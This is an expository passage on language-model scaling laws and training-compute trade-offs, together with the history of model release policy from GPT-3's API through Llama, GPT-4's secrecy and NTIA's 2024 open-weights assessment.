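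Porian and colleagues have the better evidence for what happened in 2020, because they reran experiments at a similar scale, with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's test. When they combined tuned settings with the old counting and the old warm-up, they got an exponent of 0.72. This suggests that counting and warm-up together explain the adjusted figure, but the steps in the table don't show how much each contributes, since the effect of a correction may depend on the order in which the corrections are made.

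All these problems become less severe as models grow. They are hard to detect because an error that shrinks steadily with model size looks like a scaling trend.

### Errors in the parameter counts

Miscounted parameters might have distorted the Chinchilla results, as they could have distorted those of the 2020 study. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper with the network dimensions listed beside them. For all 50 models, the standard formula gave a count that differed from the published one, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A non-standard formula with five attention matrices per layer, instead of the usual four, reproduced 44 of the 50 published counts.

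The discrepancy mattered little. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with the published parameter counts and with both sets of recalculated ones, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in all three fits. The ratio fell by only about 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, and was steadiest with the standard counts.

They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see which errors would undermine the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the recommended ratio but keeps it the same at every budget. Random errors mainly widen the uncertainty. The trend across budgets changes if the error varies with model size, or if every count is off by the same number of parameters, which distorts small models most. When the researchers went from subtracting about 40 million parameters from every model to adding 40 million, the fitted α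 rose from 0.20 to 0.48. With β unchanged, this would lower the parameter exponent from about 0.65 to 0.43. Leaving out embeddings resembles the subtraction and pushes the result towards the 2020 rule, as Pearce and Song found.

The study is evidence against one kind of mistake in the Chinchilla result, but it relies on DeepMind's original runs and the same formula, so it cannot show whether 20 tokens per parameter is right for other data or network designs. Porian and colleagues' experiments are a more independent check because they used new models and different text.

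### How much compute the new split saves

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much compute is saved by switching from the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule. Assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct, they calculated the loss of a model that follows the 2020 rule, then the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between parameters and tokens. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the 2020 rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The best split would need 3.7 times less compute.

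That figure is probably too high, because the calculation uses the rounded constants from the faulty fit. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives a saving of about 2.4 times. With either set of constants, the saving increases at larger budgets, where the 2020 rule gives ever fewer tokens per parameter.

Developers did not follow the 2020 rule exactly, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, so the actual saving depends on how each developer would otherwise have trained its models. Gopher, for example, was trained on more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends for its compute. Under the refitted formula, a model with about 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would match Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute.

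A twofold saving is valuable when a training run costs millions of dollars, but it is small compared with other advances. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch from LSTMs to transformers with a 352-fold gain at the same budget, though they extrapolated that figure a long way from small models.

### What "20 tokens per parameter" means

A ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. This ratio applies to dense models that see most of their text only once.

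Missing the ratio by a moderate amount costs little. The table uses the refitted formula to compare five ways of spending Chinchilla's compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 1.994 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 1.979 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 700 billion | 5 | 1.978 |
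| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 1.992 |

At fixed compute, halving or doubling the model's size changes the ratio of tokens to parameters fourfold but raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats. The best split could reach the 35-billion-parameter model's loss with about 17% less compute. Because the loss changes so little near the best split, experiments have trouble locating it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

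The ratio is not constant either. In the refitted formula, it falls from about 22 tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOP to 16 at 10²⁶. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, saw signs in their data that the best models at large budgets might be smaller than their power laws predict, which would raise the ratio. It also seems to vary with the text and the training method. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that better text favours fewer tokens per parameter, while the team behind MiniCPM, a family of small models, found that its models needed more. Porian and colleagues doubt both explanations. They suspect that repeated text affected one of DeepSeek's results, and the best ratio for their own models was still close to 20, even though those models include most of the design improvements to which the MiniCPM team attributed its higher ratio.

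A model keeps learning past 20 tokens per parameter. If DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on another 1.4 trillion tokens, doubling the training compute, the formula predicts that its loss would have fallen by 0.017 nats. The best use of that compute would have lowered it only slightly more. The ratio also leaves out the cost of running the finished model, so developers later trained smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

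## 2020 to 2024: from gated interfaces to downloadable weights

After publishing GPT-2 in full, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, which it opened to approved users on 11 June 2020. Over the next four years, other developers' approaches ranged from publishing a paper without releasing the model to letting anyone download a model with 405 billion parameters.

### GPT-3's waiting list

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing its models' parameters. Selling API access would help pay for its research. The models were too expensive for most organisations other than large companies to run. And OpenAI could restrict access to an API if the technology turned out to be harmful, which it could not do once the parameters were published.

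OpenAI's API started as a private beta. Early users included Reddit and the Middlebury Institute, which had studied extremist uses of GPT-2. Before launching an application, a developer had to pass a review that covered who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. OpenAI was most wary of open-ended applications, which return any amount of text on any subject, because spammers and propagandists could easily use them. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting topics or output length, or by having a person check the text. OpenAI cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

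Researchers could apply to a separate academic programme. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, but OpenAI had started with very few and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation. That month OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021, crediting better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before launch and monitored use. Its rules banned nine kinds of content, including malware, spam and text meant to influence politics. OpenAI also banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The announcement gave no figures for rejected applications or blocked users, so outsiders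 could not judge how well the controls had worked.

### What an API lets a developer control

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this kind of arrangement and gave a rationale for it. A model's file can be copied as well as used. Structured access lets people use the model while withholding the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. The developer needs to control who may use the model and for what. It also needs to control modification and reproduction, because anyone who can retrain the model can remove the other safeguards.

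| What the developer may want to do | With an API | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Monitor requests | Impossible when people run it on their own machines |
| Stop a particular user | Close the account | Sue under the licence, if there are grounds |
| Fix or withdraw the model | Change it for everyone at once | Publish a new version, while old copies remain |
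| Keep safeguards in place | Run filters on its own servers | Users can remove them |
| Limit the volume of output | Set quotas | No control |

Shevlane argues that withholding some of the information is a poor substitute for these controls. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it for anything. Shevlane makes a similar point about GPT-2's staged release, since a smaller model may write less convincing fake news but is also worse at everything else.

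An API allows finer distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable uses. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-3 suggested that the company would probably accept a chatbot limited to mathematics but wanted to avoid open-ended ones. A developer could build the limited version by inserting each user's question into a template with examples of mathematics questions being answered and other questions being refused. Because the template passed through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could in principle notice if the developer later loosened its restrictions.

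These controls have limits. Users can word requests to get around a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaking, and they can train a new model on an API's output. Providers can monitor the text a user receives but not what the user does with it.

### Papers without models, and models on application

DeepMind published a detailed paper about Gopher in 2021 but gave outsiders no access to the model. Google described PaLM in April 2022 but did not announce an API for it until March 2023. Other researchers could learn from the reported sizes, training data and scores but could not test the models themselves.

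Meta took a middle course in May 2022 with OPT, a family of models whose largest version, OPT-175B, was the same size as GPT-3. Its paper, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), argued that paid APIs were not enough for research and that only a few well-funded laboratories had full access to models of this size. It also said that limited access had slowed work on bias, toxicity and robustness.

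Meta offered OPT-175B to approved applicants under a noncommercial licence. Eligible applicants included academic researchers and people affiliated with governments and civil society, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). IEEE Spectrum reported that Meta still considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and that Joelle Pineau, a leader of its AI research, wanted the wider research community to examine the model.

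Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported more than 4,500 requests by 26 July and 668 organisations in 49 countries with access, including about 300 universities. The requests came from individuals as well as institutions, so these figures do not give an acceptance rate. Approved researchers also needed hardware that could handle a file of about 350 gigabytes.

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, followed in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project built it, and anyone could download it. Its Responsible AI License banned certain uses, but there was no technical barrier to them. The licensor could take legal action after misuse but could not see what people did on their own computers.

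*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged such release choices on a scale of six levels. Its author, Irene Solaiman, had been lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2's release and was by then at Hugging Face.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement, a paper or selected outputs | Gopher |
| Staged release | The system in steps, with time to study it in between | GPT-2 |
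| Hosted access | A website or app for entering prompts | ChatGPT |
| API access | A connection for other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The parameters, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Parameters, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

At several of these levels, the developer must also decide whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Solaiman surveyed models released from 2018 to 2022 and found that models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally near the open end, while more powerful models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Developers may have kept powerful models closed because they posed greater risks, but large companies built most of these models and also had commercial reasons to keep them closed, so the pattern does not show that caution was the cause.

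### LLaMA and its successors

Solaiman also warned that restricting downloads to approved people was unreliable, because researchers could pass the files on. Meta's LLaMA models leaked within weeks of this warning. Meta had announced the family of models, which ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered it to researchers on application. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could no longer control who had the models.

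The leak mattered more because the models were small for their ability. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 14 gigabytes, so many more people could run it than could run OPT-175B. The largest was among the best models available. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published that March, lists LLaMA's 84.2% on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, as the best score by another developer's language model that wasn't trained for the test. GPT-4 scored 95.3%.

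Meta then stopped trying to limit its main models to researchers. In July 2023, 14 months after calling OPT premature for commercial use, it released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed commercial use by all but the largest technology companies. On 23 July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, which it presented as competitive with the leading closed models. Both count as downloadable rather than fully open on Solaiman's scale, since Meta did not publish the training data. The 405B model's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

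### GPT-4 without a parameter count

OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed little about how it built GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes the model as a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned using people's ratings of its answers. It omits the number of parameters, the training compute, the hardware and the details of the dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

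OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview with Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the company withheld details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition at the time. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became capable of more harm. Competition explains withholding the parameter count, which helps a rival plan a competing model but is of little use to a spammer, who needs the model itself. The safety argument is stronger for training methods, which could help a well-funded group build a similar system without OpenAI's safeguards.

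Critics suggested other motives. In Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech argued that OpenAI was just protecting its market position, since anyone with enough resources could do the same work. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic suspected, without direct evidence, that OpenAI also hid its training data to make copyright lawsuits harder. Artists had sued Stability AI over an image generator trained on a public dataset, in which people could check for their own pictures, and such checks are harder when the data is secret.

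Outside researchers could learn much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. GPT-3's paper gave its parameter count and number of training tokens, so anyone could estimate its training compute and compare the model with the scaling laws. The paper also listed test scores for each size of model, which GPT-4's report did not. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the GPT-3 models it sold through the API, but the research collective EleutherAI could estimate them by running tests and matching the scores to those in the paper.

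Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI to say whether GPT-4 had seen test questions in training. OpenAI disclosed that parts of the BIG-Bench benchmark had accidentally entered the training data, and left it out of its results. It had deliberately included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. Without the dataset, outsiders could not check for further overlaps. Schmidt noted that they could not examine the data for bias either. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face objected that the report omitted the environmental cost of training and the hours worked by human raters.

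Far more people could use GPT-4 than Gopher, but DeepMind disclosed far more about how it built Gopher than OpenAI did about GPT-4. A more accessible model can therefore be less documented, which a single scale from closed to open does not show. Solaiman partly accounts for this by listing the model separately from the materials needed to assess its risks or reproduce it.

### The extra risk from open weights

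Meta released Llama 3.1 405B while the US government was deciding whether to restrict such releases. An executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for advice, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) appeared on 30 July, a week after Meta's model.

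NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk of harm beyond what people could do with closed models, other technology such as search engines, or open models already in circulation. It said this test does not excuse publishing an unsafe model just because another one is available.

| Possible harm | What open weights could add | Evidence by July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Fine-tuning on specialist data with nobody watching | No model, open or closed, helped more than information already on the internet |
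| Cyberattacks | Cheaper phishing and malware | Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal login details, but free hacking tools already existed |
| Sexual images of children or of people who did not consent | Image generators fine-tuned on pictures of a victim, without filters | People already used open models for this |
| Military use by rival states | Strong models without the chips needed to train them | Some experiments, with unknown effect |

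The finding on weapons applies only to models that existed in mid-2024. NTIA warned that better multi-step reasoning or training on sensitive data could change that finding, so it can't be used to judge a much stronger model.

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for abusive images. Closed services can block requests for them, but in early 2024 people still used one to make fake intimate images of the singer Taylor Swift. The executive order covered only models with "tens of billions" of parameters, and NTIA knew of no open image generator with more than 10 billion, so the order's definition missed the models behind the best-documented harm. NTIA's *Recommendations* pointed to another weakness in the definition: Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

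### Arguments over publishing weights

Opponents of open weights stress that publication is permanent and that users can remove a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a new model, and people can share the altered copy. Supporters reply that users also jailbreak closed models. That narrows the difference, but a company running an API can still screen requests, check fine-tuning data and repair weaknesses, and NTIA found that these measures do not work reliably on open models. How much the remaining difference matters depends on what the model can do without safeguards.

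The best-supported argument for openness is that it helps research and privacy. Outside researchers who have the parameters can examine a model's internal workings, and auditors can test a developer's claims. Llama 2, for example, made it easier for outsiders to study training on human feedback. Hospitals and banks can run a model without sending confidential data to its developer. On research, Shevlane argues that developers could offer deeper access without releasing the parameters. A researcher could submit an analysis tool, and the developer could run it and return the results. This could work for many studies, but the developer would still choose who may do them and which tests to allow. Access could also be scarce, as it was in GPT-3's academic programme, where demand far exceeded supply.

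Researchers also disagree about how wider access affects power. Solaiman says one of the main arguments for wider access is that it avoids concentrating power in a few wealthy companies. Shevlane argues, however, that a download gives people the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it, and that publishing the weights undermines any attempt to set shared rules. He adds that new tools often favour people who already have power. For example, employers can use AI to monitor staff far more easily than staff can use it to monitor them.

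Shevlane's distinction is useful, but he overlooks the value of being able to leave. A business that can switch to a downloaded model depends less on an API provider's prices and rules, even if it has no say in them. To address concentrated power, Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies regulate access. That was still a distant prospect in the United States in 2024, when NTIA judged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

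There are national security arguments for and against releasing weights. A country that cannot buy advanced chips because of US export controls can still download an American model trained on those chips. But wide use of American models could give the United States more influence over international standards, and withholding weights does not stop adversaries from using the models. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked groups using ChatGPT, a closed service, for cyber operations. These groups did not need open weights, but OpenAI could act against them only because it ran the service.

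### NTIA's recommendation

NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while preparing to act, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out in future. A ban would also have made it harder to gather that evidence. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence through research and audits, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and intervene if a threshold was crossed. The government could limit access to the weights or reduce the risk in other ways, such as better email filters against phishing or controls on physical materials.

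NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a model's danger might appear only after developers had released its weights, when restricting them would be too late. It therefore proposed using the leading closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years. It called this lag the "policymaking runway".

This plan is reasonable if open models take long enough to catch up with closed ones. If they catch up in a few months, the government has only those months to test the closed model, assess the danger and agree on a response, ideally with other countries, because a developer elsewhere could publish similar weights. Open models have since passed a trillion parameters. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, NTIA asked for thresholds in advance, but apart from an example in an appendix, it left the government to work them out later.

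## 2023 and 2024: why the leading models became smaller

According to the most widely repeated account, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The leading models that followed were probably much smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil added that if the trend up to GPT-4 had continued, models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024.

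The developers have not confirmed any of these figures. The number for GPT-4 comes from leaks, and Erdil worked out the other two from prices and speeds.

### The source of the 1.8 trillion figure

OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Ten days after the model's release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reported that it had 1 trillion parameters. The article drew on interviews with eight people but gave no source for that number, and OpenAI declined to comment.

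In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the driving-software company Comma.ai, told the podcast Latent Space that GPT-4 was an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part, or 1.76 trillion in total. He said he knew only "some rough numbers" about the model. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he might have heard the same, and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it publicly.

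In July, Patel and Wong (2023) published a more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They wrote in the free part that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. The paid part soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), it described a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. The model had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passed through two of them. OpenAI had reportedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens at a cost of about $63 million.

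The number came up again in March 2024 in a speech by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reported that he said GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) gave the model's name in his presentation as "GPT-MoE", which made it unclear which model he meant. But it also quoted a post by Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, that referred to "GPT-4-1.8T". OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figure.

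Together, these accounts are weaker evidence than they may seem. Hotz and the leaked article agree on the total but not on the number of experts, and Chintala's remark suggests that many people were repeating the same rumour. Nvidia supplied OpenAI with hardware and may have known the true size, but its staff may have been repeating the rumour too. The figure is probably about right, but nobody outside OpenAI can be certain.

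If the leaked details are correct, GPT-4 had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used only a fraction of them for each token. The two experts that processed each token held about 222 billion parameters, so GPT-4 used roughly 1.3 times as many per token as GPT-3, plus any that the experts shared. By the same account, it was trained on about 43 times as many tokens. Most of the extra training compute would therefore have come from processing more text, even though GPT-4 became the standard example of an enormous model.

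### Estimating size from price and speed

A model's size affects how fast it can generate text. To generate one token, the chips must read every parameter they use from memory. Patel and Wong considered a dense model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the chips would have to read 2 terabytes for each token, or about 67 terabytes a second to produce 33 tokens a second, which Patel and Wong judged fast enough for even the quickest readers. They calculated that a server with eight H100s, then Nvidia's newest chips, could not do this.

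Providers lower the cost by processing many users' requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each user. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down each user's answer. A provider that offers both low prices and high speed is therefore probably running a small model. Erdil used this reasoning to infer model sizes from the following prices and speeds for short requests.

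| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | $10 | 100 to 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

Erdil assumed that a provider runs its models on Nvidia's H200 chips, at a cost of $3 per chip per hour. Leaving aside what users pay for input, a chip charging $10 per million output tokens has to produce 300,000 an hour to cover its cost, or about 83 a second across all its users. At GPT-4's original price, 14 a second would be enough. He then used Epoch AI's model of inference costs to plot price against speed for GPT-4 and for scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's price and speed fitted a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, assuming that OpenAI charges more than its costs. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion,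 which he rounded to 200 billion. He warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of about 100 billion to 400 billion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was harder to estimate. Erdil thought that a very well optimised system might barely break even serving the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed. Since Anthropic probably charges well above cost, he inferred that Sonnet was considerably smaller than GPT-4. His estimate of about 400 billion parameters, which he called a guess, was based partly on how little the model slowed down even with 100,000 tokens of context.

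The markup is the most obvious weakness, because outsiders do not know how much the price differs from the cost. Another weakness is that Erdil scaled down GPT-4 as a whole, which assumes that GPT-4o uses about the same share of its parameters for each token. A model that used a smaller share could be just as fast with many more parameters in total.

Engineering can also change speed and cost without changing the model. NVIDIA's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* takes a 1.8-trillion-parameter model with 16 experts and counts 73 ways of dividing it among 64 chips. One combination produced three times as many tokens per chip as a simpler arrangement, at the same speed for each user. NVIDIA, which was advertising its next generation of chips, also claimed that they could produce 30 times as many tokens as the H100 at reading speed. Some of the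 sixfold fall in price from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could therefore have come from better use of hardware.

Models with published weights provide better evidence for the direction of change. By late 2024, the best of them on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4, which shows that a developer no longer needed anything close to 1.8 trillion parameters to match it. These scores do not establish how large GPT-4o was, so the reversal is more certain than any of the sizes Erdil gave.

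### Adding inference to the scaling law

Erdil attributes the shrinkage mainly to the cost of inference. Demand rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, probably far beyond what providers had planned for. Patel and Wong wrote in July 2023 that inference already cost several times as much as training. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the cost of training, so it stops being the cheapest choice once many people use the model.

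Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference to the calculation. They fixed the loss a developer wants to reach and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime:

minimise 6ND + 2NI, subject to E + A/N^α + B/D^β = the target loss

Here I is the total number of input and output tokens the model will process for its users. The other symbols mean the same as in the Chinchilla formula.

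Making the model 1% smaller saves 1% of the entire bill, for training and inference alike. The developer has to make up for the lost parameters with extra training tokens, but those add only to the training bill. The cheapest model is the one at which the saving and the extra cost are equal:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + I/3D)

If nobody uses the model, I is zero and this becomes Chinchilla's condition. If users process three times as many tokens as the model trained on, the bracket equals 2, and the optimum has a much larger parameter term and a smaller token term. The equations have no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

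In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects users to process 5 trillion tokens.

| | Best split for training alone | Smaller, overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 199 |
| Training, 6ND | 2.81 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.22 × 10²³ FLOP |
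| Inference, 2NI | 3.00 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.64 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Lifetime total | 5.81 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.86 × 10²³ FLOP |

The smaller model takes 15% more compute to train but 16% less over its lifetime. After about 1.5 trillion tokens of use, it saves enough compute to offset its extra training. With 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice would be even smaller, at 13.6 billion parameters, and the saving would reach 28%.

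The larger model is trained on 52 tokens per parameter, instead of about 20, because Sardana and colleagues used the constants from the original Chinchilla fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues later showed to be faulty. Correcting them strengthens the case for smaller models. With the refitted constants, the compute-optimal amount of training data for a 30-billion-parameter model is about 580 billion tokens. A model with about 14 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, would match its loss and need 31% less compute over its lifetime, assuming the same 5 trillion tokens of use.

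Counting operations also understates the benefit, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. A model generates tokens one at a time, and the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their maximum speed in training and 1% in generation, and repeated the calculation in dollars. For the same quality and about the same use, the cheapest model had 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 12.1 trillion tokens. It would cost $4.5 million over its lifetime, compared with $10.8 million for the 30-billion-parameter model.

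The method requires a developer to guess demand before training starts. If few people use the model, the extra training is wasted. The calculation also assumes that demand depends only on quality, although users may prefer a smaller model because it answers faster.

### How far overtraining can go

Meta's Llama models are an example of this change. Meta offered a 70-billion-parameter model in two successive generations but trained the newer one on 7.5 times as much text.

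| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with about 250 billion parameters trained on 4.3 trillion tokens would have achieved the lowest loss for Llama 3 70B's training compute. Its predicted loss is only about 0.01 nats lower than Llama 3 70B's, and it would need 3.5 times as much compute to process each token. The exact numbers would differ for Meta's training text and network design, but a company with many users would have little reason to build the larger model for such a small improvement.

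That prediction assumes that the formula still holds at 214 tokens per parameter. Most of the runs behind it had fewer than 100, and Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size could not catch up, however much text it was trained on. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and never repeating text. The loss kept falling throughout that range. Average scores on a large set of benchmarks rose as the loss fell, so the gains were not confined to predicting text. Gadre and colleagues trained about 100 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter and found that the loss followed a predictable law.

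Neither study found a point at which more text stops helping, but Sardana and colleagues found that longer runs improved models less than the Chinchilla formula predicted when it was fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. The choice of runs also greatly changed the formula's constants, such as the estimated loss floor, which was 0.17 nats with the short runs alone and 1.45 with all of them. No version of the formula fitted the longest runs of the smallest model well. The paper's dollar calculation, in which the cheapest model has about 1,400 tokens per parameter, is therefore probably too optimistic about training small models for that long.

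The evidence at extreme ratios is also limited. The 150-million-parameter model was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but the others were trained on at most 1,000. Models with tens of billions of parameters might behave differently.

More text also doesn't explain all of the gains in small models. Llama 3 8B took slightly less compute to train than Llama 2 70B, yet it beat the larger model on several benchmarks, as NTIA noted. The refitted formula predicts the opposite, with a loss about 0.06 nats higher for the smaller model. Better data or training methods probably made up the difference. Sardana and colleagues raise this possibility when they warn against attributing the progress between Llama generations to the amount of text. Such improvements let developers shrink a model to reduce the cost of inference without losing quality.

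### Distillation, reasoning and the shift to Chinchilla's rule

Developers can also shrink a model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. In the simplest version, the large model writes good texts and the small model trains on them. A developer with access to the large model's internal values can also train the small model to match the probabilities that the large one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities provide more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next.

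Erdil thought it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic had distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. In June 2023, Chintala had similarly suggested that OpenAI might already have merged GPT-4 into a smaller and more efficient model. Neither had direct evidence. If they were right, the largest models had not disappeared, because a developer must train a large model before distilling it, even if customers only ever use the small one. Erdil's estimates are for the models that companies offered to the public, and are weak evidence about the largest ones they trained.

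Another cause on Erdil's list is the switch from the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's. He notes that this could happen only once, which is one reason he did not expect the shrinkage to continue. The switch helps explain why GPT-4 was not larger, but it is a weak explanation for why its successors were smaller, because OpenAI seems to have moved away from the 2020 rule before it trained GPT-4. According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on almost 60 tokens for each parameter in its two active experts. Even if the shared parts of the network doubled the number of active parameters, the ratio would still be well above Chinchilla's 20. The comparison is rough, since Chinchilla's ratio comes from dense models.

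Erdil also points to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one it shows, a 500-token answer requires 5,500 tokens. That takes 100 seconds at GPT-4 Turbo's 55 tokens a second and 44 seconds at 125, the middle of GPT-4o's range. Users have to wait for the hidden tokens, so writing as fast as a person reads is no longer enough. But OpenAI released GPT-4o months before its first reasoning model, so reasoning models could have influenced GPT-4o's size only if the company was planning ahead.

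He gives a similar role to synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training. A developer can use compute to produce better training text instead of training a larger model. This too was more a reason that could apply in the future than a documented cause of the move to smaller models in 2023 and 2024.

The cost of inference is the best supported of these causes, because the arithmetic is public and Meta openly followed it when training its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled the change in April 2023. He compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

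### Smaller models with higher scores

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. GPT-4o scored 128.8, three points higher, with roughly a ninth of GPT-4's parameters if the size estimates are right.

Scores differ slightly between editions of the index. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* gives 128 for the first version of GPT-4o, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 128 for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published its model's size, 405 billion parameters, which confirms that a model less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported size could match or exceed GPT-4's score.

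Three points in 14 months is a modest gain, but the price of output fell by five-sixths over roughly the same period. Developers were using much of their progress to make models cheaper and faster.

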